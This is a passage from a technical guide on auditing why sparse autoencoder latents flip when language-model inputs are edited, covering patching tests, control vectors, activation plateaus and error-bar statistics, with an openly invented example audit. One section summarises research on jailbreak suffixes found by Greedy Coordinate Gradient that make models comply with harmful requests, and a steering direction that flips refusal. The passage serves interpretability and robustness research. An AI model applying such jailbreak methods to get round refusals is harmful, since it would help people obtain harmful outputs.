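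Even then, the network only copies features, so any change between stages is a mistake. The layers of a language model compute new features from old ones and may drop a feature after using it, which could explain some of the latents that Bolik and colleagues found only in earlier layers. No formula gives the correct features at each layer, so researchers studying a language model have to look at what the model does with the activation.

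## Checking whether flips follow the model's behavior

Suppose an edit to the sentence about the train to Paris switches off the weather latent at "snow". If the activation lost its weather content, the later layers receive less information about weather, and words such as "storm" may become less likely to follow. If the activation still contains the weather feature and the encoder missed it, the later layers receive the same content as before, so the predictions should hardly change.

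If the output changes, and the change depends on the flipped latent's direction, then the activation probably changed in a way that matters to the model. An unchanged output is much weaker evidence that the encoder caused the flip, because the activation may have picked up interference that later layers filter out. In that case, the flip reflects a real change in the activation.

Models can also repair damaged prompts. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters handle prompts with deleted, replaced or misspelled words. When a model still answered correctly, the effects associated with the repair appeared first at the damaged words, in early layers. In later layers, they accumulated at undamaged words and finally at the position that produces the answer. A latent at a damaged word could therefore flip because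 the model is repairing the input, even if the answer stays the same. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which deals with typing errors and corrupted characters, makes the more general point that a small change in output may hide a large shift in the model's internal states.

A changed output doesn't prove that the flip was right either, because an edit moves many features at once and the flipped latent may be unrelated to the feature that changed the output. A researcher can check this only by moving parts of the activation separately.

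### Measuring the change in output

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two next-token distributions. If the model gives token $x$ probability $P(x)$ in the original run and $Q(x)$ after a perturbation, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} .$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as $Q$ assigns less probability to tokens that were likely under $P$. For example, suppose that after "snow" the model originally assigns 90% probability to a full stop and 10% to "on", and that these become 60% and 40%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is $0.9\ln 1.5 + 0.1\ln 0.25 \approx 0.23$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives a different number, so the order has to stay the same throughout a study.

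KL divergence counts every change in the model's predictions, including changes unrelated to the latent. A task score is better when the latent's label suggests a specific effect. For a sentiment latent, the score could be the difference between the model's logits for "positive" and "negative". A logit is the number the model assigns to a token before converting it to a probability.

Neither a large divergence nor a small one shows whether two perturbations had the same effect, because they can change different tokens' probabilities by similar amounts. Let $P_\delta$ be the distribution after the whole displacement $\delta = h' - h$, and $Q$ the distribution after only part of it. The share of the effect that this part reproduces is

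$$R = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(P_\delta \,\|\, Q)}{D_{\text{KL}}(P_\delta \,\|\, P)} .$$

$R$ equals one if the part has the same effect as the whole, and zero if the part brings the output no closer to $P_\delta$ than the original was. When $P$ and $P_\delta$ are nearly the same, the denominator is close to zero and $R$ is meaningless. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) had this problem in a control experiment with scrambled triggers. The clean and corrupted scores were almost equal, so tiny fluctuations would have produced huge percentages, and the paper reported the raw logit differences instead. Many small edits in a flip study will cause the same problem. It is safest to report absolute changes everywhere and $R$ only where the whole displacement has a clear effect.

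### Splitting the displacement

Let $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$ be the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The original and perturbed activations are then

$$h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j + \varepsilon, \qquad h' = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z'_j d_j + \varepsilon' ,$$

where $d_j$ is latent $j$'s decoder direction. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the bias. If $F$ is the set of latents that flipped and $s_j = z'_j - z_j$ is the change in latent $j$'s value, then

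$$\delta = \underbrace{\sum_{j \in F} s_j d_j}_{\text{flipped latents}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \notin F} s_j d_j}_{\text{other latents}} + \underbrace{(\varepsilon' - \varepsilon)}_{\text{change in error}} .$$

This equation holds exactly for any code, even a wrong one, because the last term makes up for any error in the latents. The flipped part may therefore contain something that is not in the real displacement.

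Case A in the three-feature plane shows how. Feature 1 strengthened from 1 to 1.1 and the encoder wrongly switched on latent 2 at 0.66. The original code rebuilds $h = d_1$ exactly. The new one gives $1.1\,d_1 + 0.66\,d_2$, although the activation is only $1.1\,d_1$, so the error is $-0.66\,d_2$. The split is

$$0.1\,d_1 = 0.66\,d_2 + 0.1\,d_1 - 0.66\,d_2 .$$

The flipped part of the reconstruction and the change in error cancel. If a researcher adds $0.66\,d_2$ to the original activation, a model that uses feature 2 will respond strongly, even though the edit that caused the flip never introduced that feature. This shows that the direction affects the model, but not that the flip was correct.

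A simple calculation can detect this before any patching. For a unit-length decoder direction, $d_j^\top\delta$ measures how far the activation moved along the latent's direction, and $s_j$ is the change in the code. In Case A these are 0.06 and 0.66, so the change in the code is eleven times the actual movement.

Even when a flip is right, the encoder's code normally overstates the change somewhat. In the earlier example where a stray write added $0.3\,d_2$, the encoder's latent 2 went from 0 to 0.90. Its pre-activation rose only from 0.60 to 0.90, but a JumpReLU latent takes on its whole pre-activation once it crosses the threshold. Adding $0.90\,d_2$ to the original activation would therefore test three times the amount the write added. The re-optimized code gives 0.24, much closer to the true 0.3. It therefore makes sense to run every test twice, once with strengths from the encoder's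 code and once with strengths from the re-optimized code.

### The four patches

Each patch replaces one token's activation at one layer and recomputes the later layers from there. The earlier layers and the other tokens at that layer keep their values from the original run.

1. **Patch the whole displacement.** Replace $h$ with $h'$ and measure the change in output. This sets the scale for everything that follows.
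2. **Patch only the flipped latent.** Replace $h$ with $h + s_j d_j$, using the recorded change in the latent's value.
3. **Patch everything else.** Replace $h$ with $h' - s_j d_j$, which makes the whole change except the flipped latent's part.
4. **Patch only the change in error.** Replace $h$ with $h + (\varepsilon' - \varepsilon)$.

The first patch can produce a different output from the edited text. Replacing "late" with "delayed" changes the activations at both that word and "snow", but with a patch at "snow", later layers can still use the original "late". If the edit changes the output and the patch doesn't, the effect reaches the output through another token, and the flip at "snow" may not matter to it. The researcher can also check the predictions at several of the following tokens, since an altered activation may affect a prediction only later in the text.

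Combining the four results narrows down the explanation. "Large" and "small" in the table are relative to control vectors of the same length.

| Whole displacement | Flipped latent alone | Everything else | Change in error alone | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large, similar effect | Small | Small | The flip matches a change that the model uses |
| Large | Small | Large | Small | Other latents carry the effect, and the flip is incidental |
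| Large | Small | Large | Large | The SAE misses the content that matters |
| Large | Small | Small | Small | The parts only have an effect together |
| Small | Large | Varies | Varies | The flip and the change in error cancel, so the SAE is probably wrong |
| Small | Small | Small | Small | Undecided |

The result in the top row still doesn't distinguish a genuine change from a stray write, or from a look-alike sum that later layers also misread. The result in the fifth row could come from a fault in either the encoder or the dictionary, so the next step is to re-optimize the code. If the flip then disappears, there is no flip left to patch.

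The result in the bottom row will probably be the most common for latents close to their cutoffs. Researchers should report these flips as undecided instead of attributing them to the encoder.

#### Choosing the controls

Each patch needs its own control vectors of the same length as the patch, because the parts have different lengths. If a patch has a larger effect than all 99 of its controls, it ranks in the top 1%, which is easier to interpret than a raw divergence.

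Purely random vectors are too weak a control, as the matched-displacement design already showed. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) had a similar problem in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* when they built synthetic activations from sparse sums of random vectors. One of their tests failed on these activations even without noise, although it had worked on more realistic synthetic data. Differences between unrelated activations are a suitable control for the whole displacement and the change in error. For a single latent, a better control is the decoder direction of another live latent, added at the same strength.

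The comparison should also account for the direction of the flip. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* cites a 2024 finding that removing a latent affects a model much more than doubling its value. The effect of a latent switching off should therefore be compared with the effect of removing other active latents, and the effect of one switching on with the effect of adding inactive ones. Otherwise, flips from on to off will seem more meaningful because removals have larger effects.

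Sparsity can bias comparisons between SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim added the directions of inactive latents to GPT-2's activations and found that directions from sparser SAEs changed the predictions more. If one SAE's flips affect the output more than another's, this may be because it has fewer active latents rather than because its flips are more accurate.

Testing fifty flips separately, with three patches each and 99 controls per patch, takes 15,000 runs of the later layers for one pair of texts. Patching all the flipped latents as a group first, and testing single latents only if the group has an effect, takes fewer runs. A gradient can estimate the effect of every latent at once, but the estimate relies on the output responding in proportion to the size of the change. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) treats it as an empirical question how well such local derivatives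 predict the effect of a real intervention. Garg and Beck's results suggest that the derivatives are least accurate in the cases that matter most, because the model's response to corruption was much less linear in examples where it failed to recover.

### Why small changes may have no effect

A perturbation's effect is often not proportional to its size. In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel tested two predictions from theories of how models compute with features in superposition. The first is that small perturbations to real activations should barely change the output, forming a plateau. The second is that perturbations toward a feature's direction should have more effect than others. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found similar plateaus by moving gradually from one prompt's activation to another's. The output stayed almost constant within a region and changed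 sharply at its boundary. Models with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and model size.

A path between two prompts typically crossed only one of these boundaries, while hundreds or thousands of the model's internal gates changed sign. An SAE latent can likewise flip anywhere along the path, and we should expect most flips to happen where the output is flat.

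Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced the source of this flatness in GPT-2 Large. They took pairs of texts that differed only in the last token, moved between their activations in small steps, and patched each intermediate activation into the model. Plateaus became flatter and their boundaries sharper with each layer between the patch and the measurement. Holding the output of the attention blocks fixed made little difference, but fixing the output of the feedforward blocks (which process each token separately) removed the plateaus completely.

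The same flip can seem more important in a late layer than in an early one because fewer layers remain to suppress its effect. A researcher can check for this by also measuring the change a few layers after the patch. If the patch has a clear effect there but not on the output, later layers removed that effect, and the flip may well have been correct.

#### Moving gradually from one activation to the other

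Their procedure also suggests a more informative test than a single patch. Replace $h$ with $h + t\delta$ and raise $t$ from 0 to 1. For a ReLU or JumpReLU latent, in the notation of the matched-displacement design, the flip happens at

$$t_j = \frac{\theta_j - p_j}{e_j^\top \delta} .$$

In Case A this gives $(0.65 - 0.60)/0.06 \approx 0.83$. The researcher can compare this value with the point at which the output changes fastest.

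A match in one pair of texts is weak evidence, because many latents flip along the path and some will flip near the boundary by chance. If the same latent flips close to the boundary in many pairs, and more often than other latents with similar margins, it probably tracks a distinction that the model uses. If its flips are scattered along the plateau, either its cutoff is in the wrong place for that distinction or it tracks something that doesn't affect the next token.

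#### Do later layers suppress interference?

Interference usually comes from many weak overlaps, so it should look like a mixture of directions. A model that filters it out should respond less to a mixture than to a single feature's direction of the same length. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in Gemma 2 9B by rotating early activations toward one direction, toward another, and toward mixtures of the two, and recording the angle at which a late layer's response passed a threshold. They summarized the results with an exponent $p$. If two directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ reach the threshold at angles $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, then a mixture with mixing angle $\varphi$ reaches it at the angle $\alpha$ for which

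$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1 .$$

When $p = 2$, the model is as sensitive to mixtures as to single directions, and a larger $p$ means it is less sensitive to mixtures. The mean $p$ was 2.42 for directions built from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and 2.28 for the decoder directions of very active SAE latents. It was 2.03 for random directions and 2.05 for the strictest control, which used averaged differences between unrelated activations. The result for contrasting prompts also held in five other language models.

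These exponents imply a fairly small effect. If the formula extends to $m$ directions that are equally effective on their own, an even mixture of them has to push the activation $m^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as far sideways as a single direction would. With $p = 2.28$, that is 4% farther for two directions and 27% farther for fifty, although the experiments covered only pairs. The true effect may be larger, because using inexact directions lowered the exponent in a toy model with known features. The exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the exact directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. At an exponent of 3.2, a mixture of fifty would have to push about twice as far as a single direction.

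So later layers probably suppress some interference, which supports leaving the bottom row of the table undecided. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge other explanations for the plateaus, such as general robustness learned in training or a mechanism that returns unusual activations to the normal range. They also report preliminary evidence that some directions with a high exponent don't otherwise behave like features, so a high exponent for a latent's direction doesn't prove that the latent is sound.

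#### Patched activations are unusual

Patching in the whole displacement produces an activation that the model computed for some text. The other three patches produce activations that the model may never compute. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* found no plateaus around activations assembled from latents, so small differences between such activations may change the output when the same differences between real activations would not.

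Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found further differences between natural and synthetic activations in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Natural activations usually get longer from layer to layer. Synthetic ones with the same mean and covariance often got shorter at first, then gradually returned to normal growth. At the best layers, growth alone separated the two kinds with an area under the ROC curve of 0.965 to 0.997, where 1 is perfect. Paths between two natural activations also crossed a region that the layers stretch, whereas pairs of synthetic activations generally shared one basin.

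The growth measure would also be a good check on patches. The researcher runs $h + s_j d_j$ through the next few layers and compares its change in length with that of natural activations. If the patched activation shrinks while natural ones grow, it may affect the output because it is unlike a natural activation. The equal-length controls help test for this because they are also unlike natural activations, but only if their length changes about as much as the patched activation's.

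Finlayson and colleagues also describe a single direction that clearly controls behavior. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from compliant answers lie in different basins along this direction. Moving the activation at a single token into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. For a latent with this direction, refusal would be a much better task score than KL divergence, and a flip that doesn't move the activation into the other basin might not affect the answer.

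### When the reconstruction error carries the effect

If the change in error alone has a large effect, the SAE may be missing something important. In an early experiment, replacing GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstructions changed the predictions much more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. This seemed to show that SAEs typically miss information that matters for the model's predictions.

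Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison on about two million tokens and confirmed the result for purely random directions. The gap mostly disappeared when they instead used differences between pairs of real activations, or random vectors with matching covariance, so most of the apparent harm came from using purely random directions as a weak control. At layer 6, the reconstruction and the covariance-matched vectors had nearly the same effect for SAEs of several sparsities, though results at other layers varied.

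The error is still not just noise. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the SAE's error vector. Write that function as $\varepsilon \approx Bh + c$. Subtracting the errors for the two activations gives

$$\varepsilon' - \varepsilon \approx B\delta ,$$

so the predictable part of the change in error is a transformed copy of the displacement. It probably contains features for which the dictionary has no good direction. The unpredictable half may be different in kind, and Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE itself introduces some of it. Fitting $B$ on ordinary text and patching the two halves separately would show which one changes the output. An effect from the predictable half would point to content that the SAE fails to represent, while an effect from the other half could be a side effect of a bad code.

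Larger SAEs mostly perform poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones, so training a bigger SAE may not fix the problem for a particular text.

### Running the model on the SAE's reconstruction

A related test removes the error completely by replacing the activation with its reconstruction $\hat h'$, then checks whether an attack on the model still works. If it does, the directions in the dictionary carry enough of the attack to change the output, and at least some of the changes in the code come from the model.

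Stevinson and colleagues did this for attacked images in an appendix to both the 2025 version of their paper, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, and the 2026 version. Nearly all the attacks still worked with the SAE at layer 2, 5 or 8. The controls make this more convincing because they show that the SAE itself did little damage at those layers. Accuracy stayed at 99% on clean images and 98% on images with random noise. At layer 11, the SAE weakened the attacks somewhat, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images by 14 percentage points. Its reconstruction there is poor, so it may have weakened the attacks only by disrupting the model's processing in general.

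This test keeps the code and drops the error, so it covers only half of the split. Patching the change in error would show whether the error alone is also enough to cause the misclassification. The result is most informative if the reconstruction replaces the activations of all the image's tokens, because any unreplaced token would still carry the attack to later layers.

#### Attacks on language models

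The results for language models are quite different. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted SAEs into Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and tested jailbreaks, inputs that make a model comply with harmful requests. Their main attack used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to find a 20-token suffix for each request.

Suffixes optimized against the unmodified Gemma 2 9B worked on 77.3% of requests. With an SAE inserted at layer 20, the same suffixes worked on 0.9% of requests when about 11 latents were active per token, and on 21.2% when about 310 were. Removing the reconstruction error therefore eliminated most of the attack's effect, especially when the error was larger.

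If the attack fails when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, its signal may lie in the part that the SAE fails to rebuild. But a suffix optimized for one exact model may also be so fragile that any disturbance of that size would break it. Both explanations predict that the attack will fail more often with sparser SAEs, because their errors are larger. Adding a covariance-matched vector as long as the error, while leaving the error in place, would separate the two. If the attack survives that but not the reconstruction, the error probably contains something the attack depends on.

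Attacks can also work through the part of the activation that the SAE keeps. Researchers optimized suffixes against Gemma with the SAE in place, so the suffixes could influence later layers only through the reconstruction. Between 18% and 44% of these suffixes still worked on the unmodified model. The strongest latents for suffixes from different models also had an average overlap of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for random text. Strings of odd tokens may share latents whether or not they succeed as attacks, so failed suffixes would be a fairer comparison than random text.

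The attack's success also depends on the layer where the SAE is inserted. Suffixes for the unmodified model worked on 0.9% of requests with the SAE at layer 5 and on 51.4% at layer 35, although the increase was not steady. By layer 35, the model may already have turned the attack into a decision to comply, which the SAE's directions can represent. Inserting the SAE sometimes changed the model's behavior even without an attack. Gemma complied with 12.2% of harmful requests that had no suffix when the SAE was at layer 5, and Llama 3.1 8B complied with 23.9% when it was at layer 27. At those layers, a change in the attack's success is hard to interpret.

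The choice of SAE may matter even more. In tests that varied sparsity at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, at most 2.3% of transferred suffixes worked. In a separate comparison on 50 requests with the same language model, 34% worked. Saiyed and colleagues used a different collection of SAEs for the sparsity tests than for their main experiments, which might explain the gap.

Saiyed and colleagues did not count flips, but they found that the reconstruction often loses the effect of a jailbreak suffix. Many flips under attack could therefore be side effects of a displacement whose important part lies outside the reconstruction. The four patches would test this directly by moving the flipped latents and the change in error separately at every token of the suffix and checking which makes the model comply.

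## Running the tests together and dividing up the flips

No single test can identify the cause of a flip, so a study of a pretrained SAE needs several tests. Their order matters mainly because some need much more compute than others. Counting flips takes one pass through the model and the encoder for each text, while patching one latent with 99 controls takes a hundred runs of the later layers. It makes sense to start with the tests that need the least compute and save the rest for flips that are still unexplained.

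### A working order

1. Run the whole procedure on synthetic activations with known features and planted faults, to learn how often it assigns the wrong cause. *SynthSAEBench* is a reasonable choice, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.
2. Measure the baseline flip rate on paraphrases. If the edits under study flip no more latents than paraphrases do, the instability is general and has little to do with those edits.
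3. Measure the displacement at the SAE's layer. This uses activations that the researcher has already saved. It also exposes misaligned tokens and sets the length of the control vectors.
4. Re-optimize the codes. This separates encoder error from the other causes, and it requires no training.
5. Look for the remaining flips in a second SAE. Training one is expensive, but public collections sometimes have several for the same layer.
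6. Patch the flips that recur.

Re-optimization is slower than encoding, but still fast enough here. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports about 1.8 million tokens per second for a trained encoder on one GPU, and 13,000 for orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy solver that refits all its chosen latents at each step. At the lower speed, a few hundred activations take a fraction of a second.

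In this order, flips explained by an early test never reach the later ones, so a random sample of perhaps 50 flips should go through every test. If patching finds an effect on the output as often for flips that vanished on re-optimization as for flips that recurred, patching does not help separate the causes.

It is also worthwhile to do a null run, which applies the full analysis to a system that lacks the mechanism in question, such as a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this, and its title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which standard analyses found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. If the audit finds as many "genuine changes" in a random network as in the trained one, that result provides little evidence about what the trained model learned.

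### What to fix in advance

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest precedent on real models in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. They kept each SAE's decoder and refitted its codes. They built patches from the old and new codes for the same group of latents, and checked whether each patch reversed a model's grammatical choice, such as "is" over "are". For one Llama SAE, they fixed the analysis before measuring 304 new inputs.

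The original patches reversed the choice on 175 of those inputs. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled the refitted patches to the same length as the originals, 11 of these reversals disappeared and one new reversal appeared. When they instead matched the KL divergence that each patch caused, every outcome stayed the same. Someone who chose the scaling rule after seeing the results could therefore report either some disagreement between the codes or none.

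Their refits could use only latents that the encoder had switched on. Such a refit can correct a false activation but can't restore a latent that the encoder missed, so auditing flips requires a solver that can use the whole dictionary.

Before looking at any results, a researcher should write down:

- the smallest change in value that counts as a flip, and the margin below which latents go into a separate count;
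- the solver's penalty, chosen on unperturbed activations, and the range of penalties for the sensitivity check;
- the rule for matching latents between SAEs, such as a cosine of at least 0.8 and similar activity on separate text;
- the perturbation budget, meaning how many tokens may change or how far the activation may move, and how long any search may run;
- the rule for scaling patches and their controls.

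The plan should also state which result would count against each cause.

| Cause | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Encoder error | Over all live latents, the solver's codes contain as many flips as the encoder's |
| Dictionary error | The flips recur in the re-optimized codes of SAEs trained with other seeds and sparsity levels |
| Model-side interference | Matching latents in other SAEs do not flip, or readers agree that the edit really changed the relevant content |
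| Genuine change | Readers who don't know which latents flipped find no corresponding difference between the texts |

### An audit with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher edits 20 prompts and finds 50 encoder flips in each, or 1,000 in total. Re-optimizing the codes removes 550 of them. Of the other 450, 300 recur in the re-optimized codes of a second SAE. In 120 of those 300 cases, patching the flipped latent changes the output more than patching any of its 99 controls.

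| Result | Flips | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishes on re-optimization | 550 | Encoder error |
| Survives, but has no matching latent in the second SAE | 90 | Unassigned |
| Survives, but the matching latent does not flip | 60 | Dictionary error |
| Recurs, but patching does no more than the controls | 180 | Unassigned |
| Recurs, and patching does more than the controls | 120 | A change in the activation, either interference or genuine |

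**Re-optimization.** The researcher may conclude that 55% of these flips would not occur if a solver with this penalty replaced the encoder. The total could fall by less than 55%, because the solver's codes may contain flips that the encoder's do not. If there were 200 of these new flips, the total would fall from 1,000 to 650.

The result is also weak evidence about other SAEs. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that replacing the encoder barely helped, whereas *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* attributes most of the shortfall on larger models to the encoder. In its most compressed SAEs, solving for the code with the same dictionary raised a score for preserving the model's predictions by 0.073 on a Qwen model and 0.118 on a Llama model. Neither paper reports flip counts, but their disagreement is a good reason to test each SAE separately.

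The dictionary could still have caused any of the 450 surviving flips, but the 300 that recur with the second SAE are not peculiar to one training run. *SALVE* (2025) makes a similar inference from ten autoencoders trained with different seeds. Some classes were more sensitive to edits than others whichever autoencoder the researchers used, and the paper attributes this mainly to the underlying model, but only for a fixed training objective. The audit's inference also holds only for a fixed training objective.

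The 90 flips with no matching latent count as missing data, which leaves 60 as evidence of dictionary error.

**Patching.** By chance, about 3 of 300 patches would beat all 99 of their controls, so 120 is far more than expected. Twenty controls per patch would be enough to show this, since about 14 patches would then beat all their controls by chance, but not enough to identify which latents are responsible. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among accepted results, would accept 120 of 300 results at a 5% limit only if each had a p-value of at most $0.05 \times 120/300 = 0.02$. The smallest possible p-value with 20 controls is $1/21 \approx 0.048$, which is too high, while 99 controls allow a p-value as low as 0.01.

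The 120 flips correspond to directions that affect the output, but someone still has to read the texts to judge whether the relevant content changed. The 180 flips without a clear effect may reflect changes that later layers suppress, or a fault that both SAEs share. These 180 and the 90 unmatched flips remain unassigned, for a total of 270.

### Prompts are the sample

If the 1,000 flips were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 55% would be

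$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{1{,}000}} \approx 3.1 \text{ percentage points.}$$

But all 50 flips in a prompt come from the same edit. Suppose that whether one flip vanishes has a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$ with whether another flip from the same prompt does. Each flip then shares some of its variation with 49 others, which multiplies the variance of the estimate by

$$1 + (50-1) \times 0.1 = 5.9 .$$

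The margin grows by the square root of this factor, to about 7.5 points. The 1,000 flips contain as much information about the share as roughly 170 independent ones.

Collecting more flips from the same 20 prompts hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would reduce the margin only to 6.9 points. Taking five flips from each of 200 prompts would reduce it to about 3.6 points with the same total of 1,000 flips. The sample size that matters is therefore the number of prompts, which researchers should choose first.

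*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that computes the standard error directly from the data, without guessing $\rho$. The formula adds up the products of deviations within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it gave a standard error three times the naive one. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions, which for the audit means reporting 20 prompts as well as 1,000 flips.

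Prompts can be related too, so twenty edits built from four templates may be closer to four independent observations than twenty. Zhang and colleagues treated sentences that shared nouns as one block and resampled whole blocks to estimate uncertainty.

Even the 7.5-point figure is too small, because the factor of 1.96 assumes a large sample. For 20 prompts, the t-distribution gives a factor of 2.09, which raises the figure to 8 points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such normal approximations for samples of fewer than a few hundred. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a Python library that resamples whole groups and estimates how many items a comparison needs, but resampling can't make up for having only 20 prompts.

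### Correcting for solver noise

A solver that stops too early may flip some latents at random. To measure this, a researcher can build control pairs by solving for the same activation twice from different starting codes. The activation hasn't changed, so any flip between the two solutions is noise. The controls should use latents with margins like those in the audit, because noise mostly affects latents near their cutoff.

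Suppose that 10% of these latents flip in a way that the audit would count as a surviving flip. Suppose also that the solver reproduces 95% of the flips that a fully converged run confirms. If $\theta$ is the share of encoder flips that would survive with an exact solver, the expected share in the audit is

$$p = 0.95\,\theta + 0.10\,(1-\theta).$$

The audit found $p = 0.45$, so

$$\theta = \frac{0.45 - 0.10}{0.95 - 0.10} \approx 0.41 .$$

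About 59% of the flips were therefore encoder errors, compared with 55% before the correction. The method is called the Rogan–Gladen correction, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

The noise also makes the dictionary look worse than it is. About 59 of the 450 surviving flips would be accidents, and few of those would recur in a second SAE. If a fifth of these accidental flips have no matching latent and the second solver is equally noisy, about 42 of them end up among the 60 flips that seemed to show dictionary error. Only about 18 of the 60 would then be evidence against the dictionary.

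The error rates are also estimates, so correcting for them widens the margin of error. With 200 control cases for each rate, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a margin of about 9 points, after allowing for the grouping by prompt. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles both sources of uncertainty by simulation. For the audit, its method would resample the prompts, draw new error rates from their estimated distributions, apply the correction, and repeat these steps 10,000 times. If the observed share is below the false-positive rate, the correction gives a negative number, which the paper replaces with zero.

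The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that mistakes in these rates are divided by the correction's denominator, here 0.85, so they grow as the test gets worse and the denominator shrinks. If the true false-positive rate were 20%, perhaps because the audited latents were closer to their cutoffs than the controls, $\theta$ would be 0.33 instead of 0.41. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for two models made the better model look worse, with apparent confidence. Anyone comparing two SAEs should therefore measure the solver's error rates separately for each.

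Error rates from the toy run can apply to the real SAE even if the mix of causes differs, but only if the chance of misdiagnosing each cause is similar in both. Nobody can check this directly, so it is safer to apply the correction with several plausible rates and report the range of results. For solver noise, running the solver for longer is simpler because it leaves less to correct.

### Why the shares need not add up

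Some flips can't be assigned to a single cause because the causes can act together. In Case A of the three-feature plane, for example, either repair alone, replacing the encoder or removing the overlap between the features, would have prevented the flip. The shares of flips that each repair would prevent can therefore add up to more than 100%.

By contrast, when the learned direction is also tilted by three degrees, either fault is enough to cause the flip, so repairing only one changes nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and describes it as a major reason why causal experiments on neural networks support incompatible explanations.

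A toy model with known features shows how much the order of repairs can matter. Suppose the researcher counts false flips for each combination of encoder and dictionary, again with invented numbers:

| | Learned dictionary | True dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass encoder | 1,000 | 600 |
| Solver | 450 | 250 |

Replacing the encoder first removes 550 flips, and correcting the dictionary then removes another 200. In the opposite order, correcting the dictionary removes 400 and replacing the encoder then removes another 350. Neither order is more correct, so the encoder accounts for 35 to 55% of the flips and the dictionary for 20 to 40%.

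In a language model, the column for the true dictionary is missing, so only one order is possible. The unassigned flips add a further range. After the correction for noise, the audit supports the following statement:

- Re-optimization removes about 59% of the encoder's flips, give or take 9 points.
- Dictionary error accounts for between 2 and 29%.
- A change in the activation accounts for between 12 and 39%.

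Each lower figure counts only the flips with evidence for that cause, and each upper figure adds all the unassigned flips. The encoder's errors could exceed the 59%, because the encoder might have produced some of the surviving flips even with a perfect dictionary.

### Checking someone else's claim

These questions apply to any study that blames "the SAE" or "the model" for unstable latents.

- Did the researchers measure the activations? Li and colleagues define robustness on the whole path from the input text to the SAE's code, so a poor score could come from either the model or the SAE.
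- If they blame the encoder, did the flips vanish with the same dictionary, a similar number of active latents and a converged solver? Did they also count the solver's new flips?
- If they blame the model, do they have more evidence than flips that survived re-optimization? The flips should also recur in SAEs trained with different settings, and patching should do more than matched controls.
- Did they search for the worst perturbations against the encoder and the solver separately?
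- How many prompts did they use, and how many trained SAEs? Chanin compared four similar types of SAE, each trained from three seeds, and found that on several standard metrics every seed produced a different winner.
- Did they choose the penalty, the matching rule and the minimum flip size before seeing the results? If not, do they show how the conclusion changes with other choices?
- Has their procedure correctly identified faults that someone planted on purpose?
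- How many flips did they leave unassigned? If the answer is none, they probably assigned some by default.
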